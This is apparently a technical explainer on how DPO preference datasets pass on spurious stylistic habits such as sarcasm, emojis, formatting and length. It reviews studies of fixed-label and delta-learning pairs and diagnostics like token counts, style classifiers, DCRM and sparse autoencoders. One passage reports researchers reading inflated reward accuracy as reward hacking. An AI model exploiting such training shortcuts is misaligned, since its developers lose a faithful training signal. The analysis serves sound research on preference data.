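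*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, makes a separate argument based on the gradient. If a spurious feature is more strongly associated with the chosen responses, its weight increases during training. The paper concludes that the feature increasingly dominates the model's scores. The initial increase does follow from the gradient, but the counts above show that it needn't continue.

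### More data and a larger β

Collecting more pairs in the same way doesn't help with a lasting habit, because both $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are averages over the distribution that the pairs come from. Going from 1,000 pairs to 100,000 from the same source reduces the standard error of the mean difference in sarcasm from about 0.02 to about 0.002, but the estimate stays at about 0.1. The extra data makes the model's weight on sarcasm more precise without moving it towards zero.

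To change what the model learns, developers have to change the distribution of the preference data. For example, they can add ties. They can also draw responses from more varied sources, since a dataset built from one fixed pair of models exposes DPO to additional systematic signals, according to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026).

Moya and colleagues mainly study what happens when a correlation changes after training. They split the trained model's shortfall in deployment into an estimation error, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a shift error, which doesn't. If sarcasm and correctness are correlated in the same way in deployment as in training, the weight on sarcasm doesn't harm the model's ranking of responses. The habit can still be a nuisance to users, because a log-linear policy with a positive weight on sarcasm writes more sarcastic responses than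 the reference model even if no correlation has shifted.

Raising the constant $\beta$ shrinks the learned weight on sarcasm but leaves its ratio to the weight on correctness unchanged. In the row with a cross-moment of zero, setting $\beta$ to 0.1 gives fitted weights of 10 for correctness and 4 for sarcasm. If two responses are equally correct and one is one unit more sarcastic, the odds of the model producing the more sarcastic one over the other are then $e^4$, or about 55, times what they were under the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the weights are 2 and 0.8, and the odds are multiplied by only about 2.2. The weight on sarcasm is two-fifths of the weight on correctness in both cases, so a developer who raises $\beta$ to suppress the sarcasm suppresses the correctness too. These values are for a model trained until its weights stop changing. At the first training step, a larger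 $\beta$ instead makes the change in the weights larger.

### What the analysis leaves out

The formula for the fitted weights assumes small margins. Moya and colleagues calculate that the straight-line approximation to $\sigma(z)$ is off by less than 0.02 when $z$ is between −1 and 1, but by up to 0.12 when $z$ reaches 2. For the counts in which sarcasm cancels out, the formula gives an implicit reward difference of 1.0 for a one-unit difference in correctness, while the exact value is $\log 3$, about 1.10. The formula also underestimated the weights in the paper's simulations once margins grew. Raising $\beta$ doesn't fix the error at the optimum, because the fitted weights shrink in proportion and $z$ stays the same.

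A bigger simplification is that the features are fixed and training only changes their weights. A language model can also change how it represents a feature. The same team's blog post, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, acknowledges this and adds that training might alter the model's beliefs or the mix of personas it draws on. The post argues that reweighting may still be roughly right for short fine-tuning runs, since models often seem to represent features linearly and reweighting existing features is plausibly the easiest way to lower the loss. That is a reason to test the theory on neural models, but the tests so far are small and artificial.

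Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on simulated pairs whose labels depended on a hidden quality score. They mixed the core and spurious features so that the network didn't receive them as separate inputs. The network's accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher when the spurious features pointed towards the better option than when they pointed away from it. On a test set with the correlation reversed, its accuracy was about 25%, and it stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

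This supports the claim about more data, but the set-up, an extreme version of the medical example, made the habit hard to avoid. One spurious feature tracked quality with a noise level of 0.15, against 1.0 for the core features, so it was a better clue to the label than the features the network was supposed to use.

The researchers also fitted a log-linear model to as many as 50,000 pairs, and its accuracy under a reversed correlation levelled off just below chance. The labels depended only on core features, so the accuracy of an unrestricted model should have recovered. This model's accuracy may have stayed low because the experiment capped the overall size of the weights.

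Researchers used DPO to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 5,000 invented choices between two hotels. Attributes such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as the building's age and the number of employees, had no effect on quality but correlated with it almost perfectly in training. The model picked the better hotel 92% of the time when the correlation held, 74% when the researchers removed it and 64% when they reversed it. It had learned to use the irrelevant details, but it must still have relied partly on the relevant ones, because its accuracy stayed above 50% even when the correlation was reversed.

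Those details are about hotels, however, not the model's writing style. *Selective Tie Learning* comes closer with an emoji test on the same Llama model. The researchers took pairs of safe and unsafe responses, always marked the safe one as chosen, and inserted emojis so that the safe response usually had more of them. They then reversed the pattern in the test set. Even after they added 500 randomly selected ties to the training data to weaken the habit, accuracy was only 59.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. But this accuracy measures how the model ranks responses it didn't write. A model can rank emoji-filled responses higher and still rarely write one if the reference model hardly ever used emojis and training raised their probability from a very low base.

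## How the choice of response sources puts style into the pairs

The gradient analysis takes the differences between chosen and rejected responses as given. In real datasets, many of those differences come from the response source, the model or person that wrote the response. Suppose one model puts emojis in most of its answers and another rarely uses them. If a developer takes every chosen response from the first model and every rejected response from the second, emojis will predict the label in most pairs, even if nobody involved prefers them.

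### Three ways to build the pairs

Huang and Goyal divide common preference datasets into three types, by where the responses come from and how the pairs get their labels. In a one-source dataset, a single model writes several responses to each prompt and a reward model decides which is chosen. In a two-source dataset with reward-model labels, two different models each write a response and a reward model chooses between them. In a fixed-label dataset, two models each write a response and the developer always marks the stronger model's response as chosen, judging strength by general reputation, such as place in a public ranking.

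All three types of dataset use the same 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For the one-source datasets, a model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form the pair. For the two-source dataset, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each wrote one response per prompt, and the reward model scored Gemma's higher in about 70% of pairs. The fixed-label dataset has the same pairs but always marks Gemma's response as chosen, so it differs from the two-source dataset only in about 30% of the labels.

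They then used DPO to train three small models (Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Gemma 2B IT) on each type of data. GPT-4o-mini judged the models' responses on three chat benchmarks. AlpacaEval measures how often the judge prefers a model's response to one from GPT-4, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer responses. Arena-Hard works similarly, and MT-Bench scores longer conversations out of 10. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates in per cent.

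| Training pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 12.57 | 14.15 | 16.07 |
| One source: the model's own responses | 22.36 | 22.80 | 27.03 |
| One source: Llama 3 8B | 19.59 | 27.81 | 25.49 |
| One source: Gemma 2 9B | 15.89 | 24.57 | 25.13 |
| One source: Mistral 7B | 15.49 | 19.43 | 22.96 |
| Two sources, reward-model labels | 14.13 | 20.01 | 22.36 |
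| Two sources, fixed labels | 13.26 | 17.79 (or 10.31) | 16.81 |

For Gemma 2B, the two sources were Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, and Mistral 7B. One-source data usually gave the best results, and fixed labels gave the worst for all three models.

### Do fixed labels make a model worse than it was?

Huang and Goyal say they do, but the evidence is mixed. Their main table gives a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 10.31 for Llama 3.2 with fixed labels, well below the reference model's 14.15. The 10.31 appears in both the preprint and the version published in November 2025. But a fuller table in the preprint's appendix gives 10.31 for a different dataset, with fixed-label pairs from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and 17.79 for the pairs from Gemma and Mistral. The main table's MT-Bench and Arena-Hard scores match the appendix's row for Gemma and Mistral, so somebody probably copied the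 AlpacaEval scores from the wrong row. Anyone repeating the claim should first check the latest version of the paper.

If the table's figure of 17.79 is correct, all three models trained on fixed labels finished slightly above their reference models. On the other benchmarks, MT-Bench scores fell for all three models, while Arena-Hard scores fell for Llama 2 and rose for the other two. The clearest harm was to Llama 2's performance outside chat. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 23.28% to 18.62% with five worked examples in the prompt, and its score on MixEval-Hard, a general benchmark, fell from 24.55 to 20.55. None of the datasets with reward-model labels lowered either score by more than two points. If the appendix is right, Llama 3.2 also fell below its reference model on AlpacaEval, but when trained on the Gemma and Llama 3 pairs.

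The evidence better supports the conclusion that fixed labels usually do worse than reward-model labels on the same responses. The average reward margin was 0.0203 with the reward model's labels and 0.0102 with fixed ones. If the labels differ in 30% of pairs, these averages imply that the reward model's average margin was about 0.022 when it chose Gemma's response and 0.017 when it chose Mistral's. The fixed labels therefore reversed many fairly clear decisions, so ordinary mislabelling, as well as style, could explain some of the drop.

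The reward margin probably doesn't fully explain the low score. Llama 3.2 still scored only 10.31 after training on the fixed-label pairs from Gemma and Llama 3, even though their average reward margin was 0.0221, higher than that of the Gemma and Mistral pairs under either set of labels.

The advantage of one source over two is less certain. The one-source datasets used the best and worst of five responses, whereas the two-source dataset had only one response from each model. When Huang and Goyal used the reward model to pick the pair with the largest margin from five responses by each of the two models, the two-source scores rose to 16.20, 21.72 and 24.41. Llama 2 then scored higher than it did with either source alone, and the other two models scored between their two single-source results. Much of the apparent disadvantage of using two sources therefore came from having fewer responses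 to choose from.

### The emoji and GSM8K cases

Huang and Goyal first noticed the effect on style in two pilot experiments with Llama 2 7B. In the chat experiment, they trained the model on the fixed-label pairs from Gemma and Mistral. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 10.43% to 8.99%, while its length-controlled rate rose from 12.57% to 13.26%. The rates probably diverged because the average response became 22% shorter, which lowers the raw rate. Performance did not fall after correcting for length, although Huang and Goyal treat the drop in the raw rate as a loss.

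The change in style was clearer. Five of the ten tokens whose share of the model's response text grew most during training were classed as emoji tokens. Most of the others were also stylistic, such as the asterisks that produce bold text and bullet points. Several of these ten tokens were much more frequent in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, so the model most likely learned to use them from the pairs.

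The count of five emoji tokens is weaker evidence about emojis than it looks. Huang and Goyal seem to count every token that stands for a raw byte as part of an emoji, but the one they name as rising in both the training data and the model's responses is 0A in hexadecimal, the standard code for a line break. Llama 2 also represents most emojis as four single-byte tokens, so several of the remaining tokens could come from the same few emojis. The model did still pick up formatting from Gemma's responses.

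The maths experiment used 6,725 problems from GSM8K, with solutions written by people as the chosen responses and Llama 2's own attempts as the rejected ones. After up to five passes through the data, the model's accuracy on new problems, without worked examples in the prompt, fell from 23.88% to 18.20%. The model tended to repeat sentences full of meaningless calculations. It also used more digits than before, as measured by token counts, and the human solutions contained more digits than the rejected attempts.

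This result is stranger than the emoji one, because the pairs must have contained a strong signal for correctness. The human solutions were presumably almost all right, and the model's own attempts were probably wrong about three-quarters of the time. But a model that solves a quarter of the problems may be unable to identify the correct solution in a pair, even though it can easily detect which one has more digits. As in the earlier medical example, an irrelevant feature may have been the best clue available. GSM8K's solutions also include calculator annotations that repeat each sum, which would account for some of the extra digits if Huang and Goyal left them in.

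Neither experiment isolates style as the cause of the lower scores. Repeated training on text the model would never have written could also have damaged its performance in other ways. Huang and Goyal also didn't train a comparison model on the same solutions with digit counts matched.

### How well style predicts the label

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues calculate how much a fixed pair of models reveals about the label. Take any feature $f$ that a response either has or lacks, such as an emoji. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen model's responses that have it, and $p_r$ the share of the rejected model's responses. A very simple classifier looks only at this feature. If one response in a pair has it and the other doesn't, the classifier guesses that the response with the feature is the chosen one. Otherwise it guesses at random.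 Its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f = P(\text{only the chosen response has } f) + \tfrac12 P(\text{both or neither have } f) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(p_c - p_r)$$

If the rejected model uses the feature more, the classifier can reverse its guesses, so the general result is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12|p_c - p_r|$. The last step works because pairs where both responses have the feature add equally to $p_c$ and $p_r$, so $p_c - p_r$ is the share of pairs where only the chosen response has it minus the share where only the rejected response does. Curci and colleagues assume that the two models write independently of each other, but the formula doesn't require this.

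Suppose the chosen model uses emojis in 70% of its responses and the rejected model in 10%. The classifier then labels 80% of the responses correctly without any information about their quality. If the chosen model is sarcastic in 6% of its responses and the rejected model in 2%, the accuracy is only 52%. These percentages are invented, since neither paper measured how often its models were sarcastic.

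The 52% figure is low mainly because neither response is sarcastic in most pairs. If the two models write independently, only about 8% of pairs differ in sarcasm, and the sarcastic response is chosen in 76% of those. The weight that DPO eventually puts on a feature depends on the pairs that differ in it. With no correlation between features, the earlier formula gives sarcasm a fitted weight of 0.52 in multiples of $2/\beta$, about the same as the 0.50 on correctness in the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs. Sarcasm would take much longer to reach its fitted weight because its first gradient step is only a tenth as large. A short training run might barely affect how sarcastic the model is, but a long run could make sarcasm a habit even though it is rare in the data.

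The formula also applies separately to each kind of prompt, or domain. Suppose half the prompts are about maths and half about cooking. The chosen model uses bold text in 80% of its maths answers and 20% of its cooking answers, and the rejected model does the reverse. Over the whole dataset, each model uses bold text half the time, so the classifier does no better than chance, but within each domain it is right 80% of the time. A language model reads the prompt as well as the response, so it can learn to use bold text in maths and avoid it in cooking, a pattern that would not be visible in the overall averages.

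If the responses come from a larger pool of models, $p_c - p_r$ varies from pair to pair, and its average is what matters. Curci and colleagues show that the average is zero when the labels depend only on relevant features and the style is unrelated to those features across the pool. A model that uses a lot of emojis would then write the chosen response about as often as the rejected one. But if stronger models generally write longer answers, length will still predict the label, no matter how many models are in the pool. The variety also has to exist within each domain, because adding more models to the pool doesn't help with maths prompts if the same two models always answer them.

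The same calculation applies to Huang and Goyal's datasets. Suppose the emoji rates are 70% for Gemma and 10% for Mistral, as in the invented example, and emojis don't affect the reward model's scores. With fixed labels, emojis predict the label with 80% accuracy. With reward-model labels, Gemma's response is chosen in only 70% of pairs, so the average difference in emoji rate between chosen and rejected responses shrinks from 0.6 to 0.24, and the accuracy drops to 62%. With one source, the accuracy is 50%. But if a real reward model gives higher scores for emojis, lists or length, as it may, the best-scoring of five responses will tend to have more of them, and using a single source won't prevent the habit.

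### The delta learning hypothesis

There is a serious case for fixed labels. According to Curci and colleagues, Geng and colleagues proposed the delta learning hypothesis in 2025. They suggested that developers could have a large and a small model from the same family answer each prompt, then treat the large model's answer as the chosen one. This doesn't need a judge, and the labels often agree with a judge's. Geng and colleagues found improvements comparable to those from judged data. They also found that training could still help when the chosen responses were worse than what the trained model already writes, provided the difference in quality was large enough and the data contained little noise.

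D'Oosterlinck and colleagues worry about training a model on chosen responses worse than its own. If the delta learning hypothesis is right, the model could still learn what makes the chosen response better than the rejected one and apply it to its own answers. The Olmo 3 team used delta pairs alongside judged pairs and found that each contributed something the other didn't.

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), however, Pan, Cai and colleagues argue that performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen response and much less on the quality of the rejected one. They attribute the benefit of a bigger contrast between the two mainly to the chosen response, which tends to be better when the contrast is bigger. When they kept the chosen responses fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, performance changed little.

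If a model learns mainly from the difference between two responses, developers should worry about stylistic differences between the large and small model. If it learns mainly from the chosen response, they should also worry about stylistic habits that the two models share. Pan and colleagues show that training amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses in a simplified setting where those responses stay fixed and the rejected ones are generated afresh during training. The GSM8K pilot partly matched this setting because the model being trained, Llama 2, wrote the rejected solutions, though only once.

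Curci and colleagues disagree with Geng and colleagues' condition about noise. In their original hypothesis, Geng and colleagues treat noise as occasional errors in correctness. But a stylistic difference between two fixed models is noise that points the same way in pair after pair, so it doesn't average out, and a large difference in quality doesn't remove it.

### Fixed pairs against a larger pool

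To test this, Curci and colleagues started from the preference dataset for Olmo 2 1B, in which many models had written the responses and a judge model had ranked them. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from a fixed pair of models, and always marked the larger model's response as chosen. They repeated this with five pairs from the Qwen3, Olmo 2 and Gemma 2 families. They also tried two mixed pools without a judge, one of seven models from the fixed pairs and another of nine mostly new models, which they sorted into three tiers by benchmark scores.

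The table shows the change in average benchmark score after DPO, in percentage points. The average covers four benchmarks for Olmo 2 1B and seven for the other models, including maths, coding and instruction-following.

| Model trained | Original judged data | Fixed pairs (mean of five) | Pool of seven | Pool of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 1B | +4.80 | −0.14 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
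| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

The original data did better than the average fixed pair for every model, though for Mistral 7B, two of the five pairs matched or beat the original data. For Olmo 2 1B, the best of the five pairs gave a gain of only 0.67 points.

The researchers looked for signs that the models had learned style by measuring reward accuracy, the percentage of training pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher implicit reward. Averaged over models and settings, it was about 27% higher with fixed pairs than with the original data. The models had become much better at predicting the labels without becoming much better at anything else. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model exploits a shortcut in the training signal. This is plausible,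 but the labels in the fixed pairs may also be easier to predict, because a judge model makes inconsistent choices, while a 32-billion-parameter model's answer is often obviously better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's.

More direct evidence comes from a classifier that used only formatting features. For responses to GSM8K problems, the researchers recorded 11 features, such as bold text, bullet points and the marks around the final answer, but not length. They measured the classifier with AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier reached 83% for an Olmo 2 pair and 100% for another pair that the researchers had picked as an extreme case. Even two models from the same family can therefore be easy to tell apart by their formatting. But these are two selected pairs in a single domain,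 and the researchers give no matching figure for the original data.

Length was an obvious clue in some pairs. The chosen response was longer in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma 2 pairs, compared with 55% of the original data. In the Olmo 2 pairs it was longer slightly less than half the time, yet those pairs still did much worse than the original data for most models. Length therefore can't fully explain the worse results, especially as Curci and colleagues used a form of DPO that divides each response's implicit reward by its length. It may still explain part of them, because the pairing of Olmo 2 32B and 1B was the best or second-best of the five for every model except Olmo 2 1B.

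The original data differed from the fixed pairs in two ways, because it had more response sources and also used a judge. The mixed pools help separate these two effects. The pool of seven is the fairest comparison with the fixed pairs because it uses nearly the same source models, and it gained at most 0.39 points over their average. The pool of nine did better for three of the four trained models, mostly because of large gains in instruction-following, but it also used different source models and ranked them differently. It still closed only about a third of the gap to the original data for Qwen2 1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, and less for Qwen1.5 4B. More variety seems to help, but most of the original data's advantage probably came from the judge or from something else about its responses.

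The small gains may partly reflect the makeup of the pools. In the pool of seven, no model appears on both the chosen and rejected sides, so a habit shared by the three large models still predicts the label. In the pool of nine, only the middle tier is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. Suppose the top tier used emojis in 70% of its responses, the middle tier in 40% and the bottom tier in 10%. Emojis would then appear in 60% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones, and would alone predict the label with 70% accuracy.

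The fixed pairs were also sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At the rates that suited the original data, they often hurt performance severely, sometimes leaving a model below its starting score. Curci and colleagues therefore tried much lower rates for many of the fixed-pair runs. They see the sensitivity as further evidence that fixed pairs distort training. But a very low rate also leaves a model close to where it began, so a change of −0.14 points could mean that the model learned little, rather than that it learned style instead of quality.

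## Checking the pairs before training

When Curci and colleagues trained models on their fixed pairs, they found how poorly the pairs worked. Training is an expensive way to test a dataset, and developers can find some of the same problems beforehand by examining the pairs. The simplest checks count words and formatting marks and need only a few lines of code, while the most expensive takes tens of thousands of calls to a language model. Sarcasm is hard to detect with most of these checks.

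### Counting tokens

Huang and Goyal found the emoji and formatting habits described earlier by counting tokens. For each token, they take the share of a response that it makes up, average that share over all the chosen responses, and subtract the average over the rejected ones. For token $t$ and $N$ pairs, the difference is

$$d(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{n(t,y_i^+)}{|y_i^+|} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{n(t,y_i^-)}{|y_i^-|}$$

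where $n(t,y)$ is the number of times the token appears in response $y$ and $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens. If a chosen response of 200 tokens contains four asterisks and the rejected response of 300 tokens contains three, the shares are 0.02 and 0.01, and the pair contributes 0.01 to the average. Developers then sort the vocabulary by $d(t)$ and read the top and bottom of the list.

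This works well for habits that have their own tokens, such as emojis, bold text and digits. Dividing by length stops a long response from dominating the average, but it can mislead. Suppose both models end every response with one emoji, and the chosen responses are 400 tokens long and the rejected ones 200. The emoji's share is then 0.0025 in the chosen responses and 0.005 in the rejected ones, so the rejected model appears to use emojis more, although both models use one per response. Measuring the percentage of responses that contain the token avoids this.

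Sorting by the difference also favours common words. If "the" goes from 5.0% to 5.2% of the text, it will rank above an emoji that goes from 0.01% to 0.1%, so sorting by the ratio as well is useful. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, some will also top the list by chance. A developer can see how large chance differences get by swapping the labels in a random half of the pairs and counting again.

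Length needs a separate check because the formula divides it out. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the median length difference between chosen and rejected responses was 64 characters in the original judged data and 723 in the Gemma 2 pairs, but zero in the pairs from Olmo 2 7B and 1B.

Token counts are poor at finding sarcasm. The sarcastic remark in the Canberra pair, "Maps do exist, you know", uses only words that are common in sincere text. Counting sequences of three or four tokens would find a stock phrase that a model repeats, but not sarcasm that is worded differently each time.

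### A classifier that uses only style

Several small differences in style can together reveal the label even if none of them does so alone. Developers can measure the combined effect by training a classifier to identify the chosen response from style features only. Curci and colleagues, for example, tried a formatting classifier on GSM8K responses. Ten of its 11 features record whether the response has a certain mark, and the last counts backslashes and dollar signs, which mark up mathematics. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to these features and tested it by five-fold cross-validation, fitting it on four-fifths of the data, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every fifth had served as the test set. They kept all responses to the same prompt in the same fifth, so the classifier was never tested on a prompt that had been used to fit it.

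Curci and colleagues classified single responses. For DPO data, it makes more sense to give the classifier the difference between the two responses' features, since the loss also compares the two responses. Almost any model will answer a recipe request with a numbered list, and taking the difference removes this shared formatting. The developer has to randomize the order of the two responses beforehand, or the classifier can score 100% by always choosing the first one.

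An accuracy near 50% means that these features predict the label poorly, at least on average. Opposite habits in two domains can cancel out, as in the earlier example of bold text in maths and cookery answers. A logistic regression with one weight per feature will miss them, so developers should fit a separate classifier for each kind of prompt and check how many pairs each kind has. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 58% could easily be luck. With 2,500 pairs, it is 1 point, and 58% would be clear evidence that style helps predict the label.

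High classifier accuracy doesn't prove that the clue is spurious. A weak model may leave out a mark the task requires because it is bad at following instructions, and then the mark reflects a real difference in quality. Curci and colleagues argue that a required mark would appear in both responses and so wouldn't help the classifier, but this assumes that both models do what the task requires.

One way to tell these cases apart is to run the classifier again on pairs whose responses are equally correct, which is easy for maths problems. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 pairs, sarcasm was correlated with correctness but had no influence on the labels. Guessing that the more sarcastic response was chosen gives 55% accuracy over the whole dataset, but exactly 50% among the 200 equally correct pairs. If accuracy had stayed at 55% among those pairs, the labels would depend on sarcasm itself or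 on something else correlated with it.

The classifier can only use features that somebody included, and no simple pattern identifies sarcasm. The developer could have a judge model score every response for sarcasm and add the score as a feature. This takes one call per response. Even then, the classifier's overall accuracy may be low enough to make the signal look harmless. It was only 52% in the earlier example, where 6% of chosen responses and 2% of rejected ones were sarcastic.

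### DCRM

Neither of these checks takes account of how much better the chosen response is. Huang and Goyal's distance-calibrated reward margin does, by dividing the difference in quality by the total difference between the responses:

$$\mathrm{DCRM}(y^+,y^-) = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

The reward margin $r_\Delta$ stands in for the desired differences. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns it into the Bradley-Terry probability that a labeller would prefer the chosen response, and subtracting 0.5 makes the result zero when the two responses score the same. ArmoRM's margins are so small, around 0.02 on average, that the numerator is about a quarter of the margin. Another reward model could give margins a hundred times as large, so DCRM values from different reward models aren't comparable.

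The denominator is a proxy for all the differences between the two responses, wanted or not. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. The second term, $p_\Delta$, is the absolute difference between the responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. The terms measure different things, since two responses can share few words and still be about equally likely. Adding 1 prevents division by zero.

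Here are two invented pairs, with DCRM multiplied by 1,000 as Huang and Goyal do.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward margin | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Edit distance | 100 | 500 |
| Log-probability difference | 19 | 99 |
| Numerator | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Denominator | 120 | 600 |
| DCRM × 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.025 |

Pair B has the bigger margin, but pair A scores more than three times as high because its responses are much more alike. The idea is that the model has less to learn from pair A besides what makes the chosen response better.

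Of two pairs with the same margin, the one with the smaller distance has the higher DCRM only if the margin is positive, although Huang and Goyal state that it always does. If the labels were swapped on a pair with a margin of 0.04, it would score −0.083 with pair A's distances and −0.017 with pair B's, so the noisier pair would score higher. In the fixed-label dataset from Gemma and Mistral, about 30% of the margins are negative, and it is better to count those pairs separately than to include them in the average.

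### Averages of DCRM

Huang and Goyal calculate a dataset's DCRM by averaging the DCRM of its pairs. You can't get this result from the average margin and distances alone. Pairs A and B have a mean DCRM of 0.054, but putting their average margin and distances into the formula gives 0.035. The table compares the two calculations for real datasets, with Llama 2 7B as the reference model. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

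| Training pairs | Edit distance | Log-prob. difference | Reward margin | Published DCRM × 1,000 | From the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's own responses | 427 | 32 | 0.0282 | 0.0454 | 0.0153 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 370 | 92 | 0.0170 | 0.0287 | 0.0092 |
| Llama 3 8B | 427 | 74 | 0.0201 | 0.0182 | 0.0100 |
| Mistral 7B | 526 | 159 | 0.0213 | 0.0159 | 0.0078 |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward-model labels | 542 | 226 | 0.0203 | 0.0113 | 0.0066 |
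| Gemma and Mistral, fixed labels | 542 | 226 | 0.0102 | 0.0043 | 0.0033 |
| Gemma and Llama 3, fixed labels | 490 | 212 | 0.0221 | 0.0208 | 0.0079 |

The published values are up to three times as high, probably because of pairs with very short or very similar responses. A pair of one-word answers with a margin of 0.04 and a denominator of 4 has a DCRM of 2.5 on this scale, a hundred times that of pair B. A few such pairs can raise the average of a dataset that is otherwise full of noise, so a developer should check the median too.

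The choice of calculation can change the ranking. Gemma's responses are better training data for Llama 2 than Llama 3's responses by the published figure, but slightly worse by the averages. The model trained on Gemma's responses also scored lower on AlpacaEval, at 15.89 against 19.59. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that the mean of the ratios isn't obviously the best summary.

### How well DCRM predicts the result of training

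Huang and Goyal compared each dataset's DCRM with how much training on it improved the model. The correlation was 0.59 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, 0.49 for Arena-Hard and 0.20 for MT-Bench. They suggest that the MT-Bench correlation is weak because the benchmark tests longer conversations, while the training data has only single exchanges. On AlpacaEval, the correlations for the separate parts were −0.51 for edit distance, −0.55 for the log-probability difference and 0.43 for the reward margin. Squaring the correlations shows that DCRM accounts for about 35% of the variation and the log-probability difference alone for about 30%, so combining the parts helps only a little. Above about 0.075 on the same scale, a higher DCRM brought no further gain, which they attribute to the limits of the reward model.

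These correlations come from 13 ways of building the data. Eight of these reselect pairs from the same pools of responses using DCRM or some of its parts, so the results are far from independent, and they might not carry over to other prompts or sources.

The fixed-label pairs from Gemma and Llama 3 don't seem to be among the 13, and DCRM does badly on them. With Llama 3.2 1B as the reference model, their DCRM is 0.0227, higher than the 0.0168 for Mistral's responses. But if the preprint's appendix is right, training on them lowered Llama 3.2's AlpacaEval score to 10.31, while training on Mistral's responses brought it to 19.43, so a developer who relied on DCRM would have picked the worse dataset.

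DCRM is also only loosely related to the proportion of differences that are desired. Huang and Goyal used GPT-4o-mini to identify the main differences in 200 pairs from each dataset. The proportion that were desired was 41.8% for Llama 2's own responses and 36.3% for the fixed-label pairs from Gemma and Mistral. That gap is modest, given that the datasets' DCRM differs by a factor of ten.

### Would DCRM detect sarcasm?

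A pair with the average figures for Llama 2's own responses has an edit distance of 427, a log-probability difference of 32 and a margin of 0.0282, which give a DCRM of 0.0153. Suppose someone adds a snide remark of eight tokens to the chosen response and the reward model's score stays the same. The edit distance rises to 435 at most. If the remark is fairly improbable under the reference model, it might lower the response's log-probability by 24. If the chosen response was already the less likely one, the log-probability difference grows to 56 and DCRM drops to 0.0143. If it was the more likely one, the difference shrinks to 8 and DCRM rises to 0.0159. The remark changes DCRM by a few per cent, and in the second case it makes the pair look better.

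The effect is larger in a very short pair. The remark about maps would raise the edit distance of the Canberra pair from about 1 to about 8, and if it affected the log-probabilities similarly, DCRM could drop to a seventh of its value. But a polite sentence of the same length would lower DCRM equally if it were just as improbable under the reference model and had as little effect on the reward score.

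A more serious limitation is that DCRM scores each pair separately and both distances are symmetrical. Suppose a fifth of the pairs in each of two datasets contain a sarcastic remark, which is always in the chosen response in the first dataset but only half the time in the second. The two datasets could have identical DCRM, even though the first teaches sarcasm and the second may not. This might also be why DCRM failed on the Gemma and Llama 3 pairs, where any habit peculiar to Gemma is always on the chosen side. And if the reward model gives higher scores to a style, that style in the chosen response enlarges the margin and raises DCRM. DCRM estimates how much useful signal a pair carries relative to the distance between its responses, and doesn't detect any particular style.

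### Finding features without a list

So far a developer has to know what to look for, except when the habit shows up in single tokens. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to discover stylistic differences that nobody listed in advance. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to describe each input with only a few features from a larger set.

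The first step is to turn each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. Call the result $e$. The autoencoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(e-b_{\mathrm{pre}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat e = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

and training adjusts the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ to make the reconstruction $\hat e$ as close to $e$ as possible. $z$ holds 32 features, and TopK sets all but the strongest to zero, leaving four per pair on average. With so few available, each feature tends to settle on one recognisable difference, such as emoji use. The sign of the feature shows which response has more of it. This step doesn't use the labels, so developers can run it before they pay anyone to label the data.

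The features have no names at first. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the responses differ, and it does this five times with different examples. For each description, a smaller model labels 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description whose labels agree best with the feature's values. They drop the feature if even the best agreement could be due to chance. This takes up to 48,000 labels per dataset. On average, about 20 of the 32 features remain.

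The last step is a logistic regression that estimates how each feature relates to the labels while holding the difference in length constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
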